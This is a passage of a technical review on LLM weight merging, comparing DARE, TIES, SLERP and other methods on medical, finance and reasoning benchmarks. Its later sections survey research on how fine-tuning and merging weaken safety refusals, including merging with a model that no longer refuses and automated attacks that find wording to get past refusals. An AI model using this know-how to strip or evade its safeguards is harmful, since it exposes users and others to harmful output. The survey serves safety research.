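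Wang and colleagues used this measure to build a merging method that corrects a layer more strongly where the fit is poor. On fourteen subjects of the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-weight model reached 67.8% with this method. It reached 60.4% when trained on the subjects one after another, 68.6% when trained on all of them together, and 66.6% with the best rival merging method. They treat DARE as a tool for one-off merges and leave it out of this main comparison. Localize-and-Stitch, which led in MergeBench, came last of the four merging methods at this size, with 65.6%, so a method's rank in one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on a different merging task.

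### Two medical models

Timilsina, Nepal and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Hierarchical Integration Method for Efficient Model Merging in Medical LLMs*, report the worst result for DARE-TIES among these comparisons. They merged BioMistral 7B with TachyHealth, a model fine-tuned to answer medical questions. Both came from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, so the merge has two deltas and an instruction-tuned base. They tested on four medical benchmarks and HellaSwag.

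| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | Professional medicine | MedMCQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct (base) | 42.97 | 75.80 | 59.56 | 42.60 | 75.12 |
| BioMistral 7B | 44.93 | 73.60 | 54.41 | 44.01 | 78.50 |
| TachyHealth | 42.89 | 74.00 | 53.31 | 42.31 | 77.17 |
| Task arithmetic | 45.80 | 77.20 | 56.99 | 46.00 | 80.48 |
| Plain average | 45.80 | 77.00 | 56.99 | 46.00 | 80.57 |
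| The team's own method | 45.40 | 73.40 | 54.78 | 43.89 | 78.46 |
| DARE-TIES | 36.45 | 68.60 | 44.85 | 34.64 | 70.09 |

DARE-TIES scored below the base and both medical models on every test. Plain averaging beat both medical models on every test and beat the base on all but professional medicine. The team's own method, which lines up the attention heads of the two models before averaging them, did not improve on plain averaging.

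The two best rows are the same method, because the merge weights add up to 1 and the base cancels out. The small differences in their scores, one question out of 500 on PubMedQA, presumably come from rounding and give an idea of how much scores can vary without a meaningful cause.

Timilsina and colleagues used a recommended default density of 0.6 for DARE-TIES, which means a drop rate of 0.4. They report that densities of 0.8 to 0.95 did better in preliminary runs, but give no scores. They give no merge weights for DARE-TIES and, like the Aloe Beta team, describe it as discarding small changes. The comparison therefore shows that one default recipe failed badly, but not how well a tuned DARE merge would have done.

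The BioMistral team's earlier merge is another reason to suspect the recipe. It dropped more of BioMistral's delta and still performed about as well as SLERP, though it used only one delta and a merge weight of 0.5. Either the second delta doesn't tolerate dropping well, or the failed merge applied the deltas too strongly.

BioMistral scored 73.6 on PubMedQA in this comparison, with five solved examples in the prompt, whereas the BioMistral paper reported 37.6 with three. Much of the forgetting that the paper's merge appeared to repair may depend on how the test presents the question.

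### One delta: a finance model and its base

Kang and colleagues studied merging a specialist model with the general model it came from, which is the kind of merge most builders of domain models need. They used eight methods to merge the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B with the finance model ODA-Fin-RL-8B. They measured general ability as the average score on four tests: competition mathematics, programming, instruction following (IFEval) and graduate-level science.

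The last two columns of the table show how much of the lost general ability merging recovered and how much of the finance gain it kept.

| Model | General average | IFEval | Finance test | General loss recovered | Finance gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base) | 64.85 | 88.17 | 79.23 | – | – |
| Finance model | 55.42 | 62.85 | 83.47 | – | – |
| Interpolation | 58.65 | 71.53 | 83.04 | 34% | 90% |
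| SLERP | 59.15 | 74.86 | 82.99 | 40% | 89% |
| TIES | 54.29 | 68.21 | 82.87 | none | 86% |
| DARE-TIES | 54.69 | 63.03 | 83.40 | none | 98% |
| AMARIS | 61.71 | 81.52 | 82.11 | 67% | 68% |

Interpolation and SLERP recovered over a third of the lost ability and lost about a tenth of the finance gain. DARE-TIES recovered none of the lost ability, and it scored close to the unmerged finance model on almost every test, including IFEval, where the finance model had lost 25 points.

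The same thing happened with Light-IF-8B, a model trained from Qwen3-8B to follow complicated instructions. DARE-TIES scored 62.43 on the general tests and 45.67 on the specialist test, while the unmerged specialist scored 62.32 and 44.67. Interpolation scored 63.69 and 41.33. DARE-TIES had the best specialist score of any merge, but it performed almost the same as the unmerged specialist.

This pattern suggests a merge weight near 1. Tuning may have chosen that weight, or the software may have cancelled λ by normalising the weights. The first explanation seems more likely, because DARE-TIES scores fell well between those of the parents in a third pair that the team merged with default settings. In either case, the 8B results provide little evidence of how DARE performs at the moderate merge weights that restore general ability.

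AMARIS, the method that Kang and colleagues propose, replaces the random mask with a choice based on data. Each layer of a model receives a list of numbers as input, which can be treated as a direction in a high-dimensional space. The method runs about 1,000 sample texts through each parent and finds input directions that are active in the specialist's field but quiet on the general texts. It then applies the delta only along those directions:

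$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta P$$

W is one layer's weight matrix, and P is a projection that removes the parts of the input outside the chosen directions. If an input has no component in those directions, the layer's output is exactly the base model's. The method adds directions one at a time and skips any that would push the total change in the layer's outputs on general texts past a limit α, set as a fraction of the change the whole delta would cause. Kang and colleagues used α = 0.2 for the 8B models.

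AMARIS recovered 3.1 points more than interpolation on general tests (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) but kept 0.9 points less of the finance gain (0.2 to 1.7). The intervals were estimated by resampling the test questions. A lower λ might have given interpolation a similar balance, so this comparison does not settle which method offers the better trade-off.

### When a merge with a reasoning model collapses

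The third pair was Qwen3-32B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, and a version that AI Singapore adapted to Southeast Asian languages. The adaptation had cut the model's score on competition mathematics from 71.9% to 19.2%. The language score is an average over Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Tagalog.

| Model | Competition maths | Code | IFEval | Languages | Tamil only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
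| Qwen3-32B (base) | 71.88 | 58.29 | 87.62 | 62.69 | 41.83 |
| Southeast Asian model | 19.17 | 27.43 | 87.99 | 67.49 | 63.04 |
| SLERP, default settings | 68.96 | 58.29 | 86.32 | 53.91 | 16.02 |
| DARE-TIES, default settings | 58.75 | 49.71 | 87.25 | 54.49 | 16.94 |
| AMARIS, tuned | 71.88 | 59.40 | 86.32 | 63.98 | 46.17 |

Merging restored most of the mathematics performance, so specialisation had not irreversibly damaged the base model's reasoning. DARE-TIES scored 10 points below SLERP on mathematics and 9 below on code, but did not trail it on IFEval. Both methods ran at default settings, so a difference in merge weight could be part of the cause. Noise in the merged weights would also produce this pattern, because small errors have more chances to matter in long reasoning. If weight errors spoiled one token in 10,000, a 200-token reply would contain no spoiled tokens 98% of the time,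 but a 10,000-token solution only 37% of the time.

That mechanism is inferred, but it is consistent with Lan and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments, where interpolating with a reasoning model worked and dropping destroyed the output.

Dropping cannot explain the merged models' failure on Tamil. Merges by SLERP, TIES, DARE-TIES and two variants of these scored between 16 and 17, far below both parents. Interpolation, which the team tuned, also fell below both parents on the overall language score, at 52.93. This means that some ability breaks down on the path between the two models, even though both models have it. The similar Tamil scores across methods suggest a shared cause, perhaps that every merge gave unusable answers on whole Tamil tasks. An average over five languages would have made this failure look like a moderate decline.

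AMARIS avoided the collapse largely by staying close to the reasoning model. Its limit α was 0.001, so the delta could cause only a thousandth of its full disturbance on general texts. The merge kept 98% of the general ability that the specialist had lost, but gained only about a quarter of the specialist's improvement in languages. Of the five languages, only Tamil improved over the base by more than chance. This trade-off is harder for builders who start from a long-reasoning model, because a merge weight large enough to transfer the domain knowledge may already interrupt the reasoning.

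### Whether DARE loses because of poor tuning

DARE's two settings, p and λ, interact, and a poor pair can make a good method perform badly, as clearly happened with the default recipe in the medical comparison. Kang and colleagues also ran their 32B DARE-TIES merge without tuning, so its 10-point deficit in mathematics is weak evidence against the method.

He and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for DARE and 10 for task arithmetic. The plain average, which has no settings to tune, still matched DARE's overall task score of 83.1 and retained more of the base model's knowledge, scoring 91.0 against DARE's 87.1. The team names TIES and DARE as the slowest methods overall because of the tuning time.

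However, the tuning covered only three values of a setting called sparsity, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which the paper describes as controlling the proportion of entries retained. If so, DARE dropped 70% to 90% of the entries in every delta, and the tuning did not test lower drop rates. The noise on each weight would then have been 1.5 to 3 times as large as the intended change. If the setting is instead the share dropped, the noise was at most two thirds of the intended change, and the result is stronger evidence against DARE.

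He and colleagues also tuned on substitute tests, such as general science questions in place of mathematics problems. Settings that suit the substitute may not suit the real test. The same problem applied to task arithmetic, however, which had fewer settings to choose from.

Stronger tuning would not justify dropping either. DARE with p = 0 is task arithmetic, so a search that includes p = 0 and tries the same merge weights can never do worse than task arithmetic on the tuning data. If the search selects p = 0 or a value close to it, tuning has removed the dropping. After their failure, Timilsina and colleagues advise using densities above 0.9 for good fine-tuned models, which means setting p below 0.1.

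None of these comparisons shows a value of p above zero beating the best λ without dropping, on fresh questions and over several random masks, which is the result needed to support DARE. Kang and colleagues state that their uncertainty intervals leave out variation between random seeds, and Yu and colleagues list a single score for each merge. Yu and colleagues come closest, with a gain on code tests when merging two or three deltas. For one delta, DARE's best result is the BioMistral team's near-tie with SLERP, and there too plain averaging was slightly ahead before further fine-tuning.

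## Tests of whether safety behaviour survives

Developers train instruct models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons and other harms. Further training can weaken those refusals even when the new examples are harmless, so a medical or legal model may be less safe than the model it came from. Several teams have tested whether merging the weakened model with a safety-trained one restores refusals, and a few of their experiments also test whether random dropping helps.

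### How harmless training weakens refusals

The usual test is to send a model a few hundred harmful requests and use another language model to classify each reply as harmful or not. The share of harmful replies is called the harmfulness rate, or attack success rate.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen instruct models separately on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and on the biomedical questions of PubMedQA. Across the eight resulting models, the average harmfulness rate on the DirectHarm test rose from 12.2% to 23.2%.

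Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. Its harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests, rose from 1.2% to 38.9%. The same training raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's rate only from 9.1% to 12.4%.

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a small change in how a model begins its replies can remove a refusal, much as training on short answers can damage instruction-following without erasing knowledge.

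### Merging a fine-tuned model back into its original

Farn and colleagues tested the one-delta merge directly. They fine-tuned three instruct models on reasoning, medical conversation, code and tool use, with three training runs for each combination of model and task. They then merged each fine-tuned model with its original at λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the λ with the best validation score on the new task. They used no safety data.

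The table gives harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI, in per cent.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Interpolation | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, medical | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, tool use | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, average of four tasks | 9.1 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
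| Gemma 2 2B, average of four tasks | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Merging reduced harmful replies in most cases, usually without lowering task performance. Interpolation raised Llama's reasoning score from the fine-tuned model's 67.8 to 69.2 and its code score from 74.2 to 75.3. It also brought Llama's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, close to the original model's. Dropout and weight decay, two common ways to restrain training, did not protect safety reliably. On the reasoning task, they left Llama with harmfulness rates of 36% and 31%.

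SLERP drops nothing, yet it preserved safety as badly as DARE on the medical task. The team chose λ separately for each method by its medical score, so DARE and SLERP probably ran at a higher λ than interpolation. The medical scores of the three merges differed by only 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale, while their harmfulness rates differed sixfold. Choosing λ by domain score alone can therefore leave most of the safety loss in place.

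Over the other eleven combinations, the average harmfulness rate was 7.5% before merging, 5.3% with interpolation, 5.2% with DARE and 5.4% with SLERP. Farn and colleagues ran DARE at *mergekit*'s default drop rate but did not state it. If that default keeps every entry, their DARE merges involved no dropping.

### Adding an alignment delta to a domain delta

Medical and financial models made directly from a pretrained model have no safety training to recover. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeAlign, which supplies safety training from the official instruct model. It adds the domain delta and the instruct delta to their common pretrained ancestor, each with a merge weight of 1.

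Thakkar and colleagues applied DARE to two published domain models built on the pretrained Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the source of the second delta. They measured the share of safe replies on 659 prompts written by people trying to provoke harmful answers ("red team" below) and on 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails set. Each domain score is the average of five medical or five financial tests.

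| Model | Medical: red team | Medical: BeaverTails | Medical: domain score | Finance: red team | Finance: BeaverTails | Finance: domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3 | 22.6 | 70.9 | 51.6 | 22.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| Domain model | 29.7 | 67.8 | 61.4 | 53.0 | 79.7 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 98.8 | 99.3 | 58.1 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 70.8 |
| Domain model after preference training | 45.8 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 49.6 | 83.7 | 74.1 |
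| SLERP | 92.3 | 95.5 | 62.2 | 92.4 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| MergeAlign | 98.3 | 99.7 | 61.3 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 74.1 |

The merged models were about as safe as the instruct model, and their average domain scores fell by less than half a point. Scores on individual tests changed more. The finance model's score on questions about company accounts fell from 74.4 to 67.6, while its score on a test of sentiment in financial phrases rose from 65.6 to 74.3. The PubMedQA score fell from 68.9 to 66.4.

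The preference-training row is a weak baseline because it comes from a low-rank add-on trained on only 7,000 examples. Training all the weights of the medical model raised its BeaverTails score to 89.6 but lowered its domain score to 58.6. Merging, by contrast, brings in all of Meta's much larger instruction and safety training with almost no computation.

Thakkar and colleagues suggest that SLERP was less safe because changing all the parameters causes interference. A simpler explanation is that their SLERP recipe gives the instruct model about half the weight on average, whereas MergeAlign adds its delta at full strength. Their trials with merge weights below 1 also did worse.

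With Qwen2.5 models, the method made a code model safer and barely affected its programming, but it made a mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. Dropping half of the entries with DARE before merging made the mathematics model safer and better at mathematics than the plain merge did, although the merge still did not work well. This is the most favourable safety result for dropping in a merge of a domain model with an instruct model, but it comes from a single pair of models whose plain merge had already failed.

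### Adding a separate safety delta

An instruct delta mixes safety with helpfulness and style. RESTA, introduced by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, adds a delta meant to contain safety alone. This delta is the difference between a safety-trained model and a version of it without the safety behaviour. The method adds half of it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{safety}}$$

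The version with DARE applies dropping to the fine-tuning delta, with p = 0.3, and leaves the safety delta whole. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruct model, on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics. They did this once with low-rank adaptation and once by training all the weights. GPT-4 judged the replies.

The table gives harmfulness rates, in per cent, averaged over the five fine-tuned models. The researchers used questions from their own benchmark, CatQA, to build the safety delta, so the other three benchmarks are a fairer test. The averages here are calculated from the individual scores, because the printed averages for models with all weights trained do not match those scores on two of the other three benchmarks.

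| Training and test | Fine-tuned | DARE only | Safety delta only | Safety delta and DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, CatQA | 33.6 | 31.5 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| Low-rank, three other tests | 18.6 | 17.2 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| All weights, CatQA | 22.2 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| All weights, three other tests | 10.9 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The safety delta removed between 61% and 82% of the harmful replies. DARE then lowered the harmful-reply rate by about one more percentage point after low-rank training and made almost no difference after full training. Dropping without the safety delta did little. It lowered the average rate on CatQA by two points after low-rank training, but only because the Hindi model's rate fell from 21.2% to 9.0%, while the average of the other four models rose slightly.

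Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that zeroing part of the fine-tuning delta lets the safety delta have more effect. But rescaling enlarges the remaining entries, so the fine-tuning delta on average opposes the safety delta as strongly as before. DARE's safety gain was small, and it came with slightly lower task scores. After low-rank training, adding the safety delta lowered the five task scores by an average of 0.8 points without DARE and 1.1 points with it.

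### Dropping compared with plain merging

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the RESTA procedure on Qwen2 7B Instruct with drop rates of 0.5 to 0.9. DARE gave fewer harmful replies than the plain merge but lower task scores, and higher drop rates made the trade-off worse. They merged low-rank adapters, for which Deng and colleagues had found that direct dropping can be especially damaging. Weakening the fine-tuning tends to reduce both task skill and harmful behaviour, so this result does not show that dropping targets the harmful part.

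The SafeMERGE paper's own method gives a cleaner comparison. SafeMERGE first trains a separate safe model on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe replies. For each layer of the fine-tuned model, it then measures how closely the weight change matches the direction in which the developer's alignment training moved that layer. It merges the safe model only into layers where the match is too weak. The paper tests three merging methods on the four models and two tasks, and the table averages the eight results for each method.

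| Model | Task score | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 60.7 | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 70.3 | 23.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain merge with the instruct model | 67.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| SafeMERGE, interpolation | 71.0 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| SafeMERGE, DARE-linear | 70.8 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| SafeMERGE, TIES | 62.3 | 12.6 | 10.3 |

Interpolation and DARE performed equally on safety and on the task, while TIES moved the models most of the way back to the original on both. The plain merge with the instruct model removed most of the added harm but lowered the task score by 3.3 points. The safe model did better because its training focused on refusals, whereas an instruct model can restore only as much safety as it has.

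Dropping is more likely to help when many deltas interfere. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged five specialists, one of them trained for safety, into Qwen 3.5 models of three sizes. When each specialist was trained to its best validation loss, the four-billion-weight merge refused 25.5% of harmful requests under plain averaging, 42.0% under task arithmetic, and 53.5% under TIES, with or without DARE applied first.

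Plain averaging gives the safety delta a weight of only one fifth, so dilution probably explains much of its low score. Comparing TIES with and without DARE better isolates the effect of dropping. For the two-billion-parameter model, the average refusal rate over eight training lengths was 38.2% with DARE and 28.4% without it. For the four-billion-parameter model, it was 54.6% with DARE and 58.8% without. For the smallest model, the difference was one point. Dropping had no consistent benefit, even in the setup that suits it best.

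### When one ingredient is unsafe

A merge can also import harmful behaviour. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged each of three instruct models with either a harmless mathematics specialist or a public model that no longer refused harmful requests. They used four merging methods at five merge weights and tested the resulting 120 models on 400 harmful requests.

| Base model | Harmfulness before merging | With the mathematics specialist | With the unsafe model |
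|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 48% | 51–65% for both ingredients | 51–65% for both ingredients |

On Qwen and Llama, harmfulness rose steadily as the unsafe model's merge weight increased. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the mathematics merges' apparent safety gain over their bases to the way the judges scored copyright requests. On Mistral, whose refusals were already weak, merging in even the harmless specialist model reduced safety.

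The results of the four merging methods, including DARE-TIES, were within 3.5 percentage points of each other. The choice of ingredient model and its merge weight therefore mattered far more than the method, and dropping did not filter out the unsafe behaviour.

Merging an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version can make it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B back towards their pretrained versions. The merged models' scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell to about the pretrained models' level of 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, so the merges lost safe behaviour without gaining dangerous knowledge. A one-delta merge that uses a pretrained model as its base will probably cause a similar loss of safety.

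### Refusing without recognising harm

A high refusal rate can hide the loss of a related ability. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) trained one copy of the small instruct model Gemma 3 1B to recognise harmful prompts and another to refuse them, then merged the two by interpolation, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. With all four methods, the merged model kept the refusals but largely lost the ability to classify prompts. The refusal delta was four to five times as large as the classification delta in each layer, so it dominated the merge.

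Direct requests are also a lenient test. Ma and colleagues took a sample of 50 harmful requests and ran an automated attack that searches for wording that gets past a refusal. Qwen merges with the mathematics specialist gave harmful replies to 10–24% of the direct requests and 28–38% of the attacks. The matching Llama merges stayed at or below 12%. The unmerged Qwen model gave harmful replies to 24% of the direct requests and 48% of the attacks, so the weakness came from the base. Merging a domain model with a base that refuses direct requests can therefore restore the refusals but leave the merged model easy to attack. Aloe Beta's developers addressed such attacks with further safety training after the merge.
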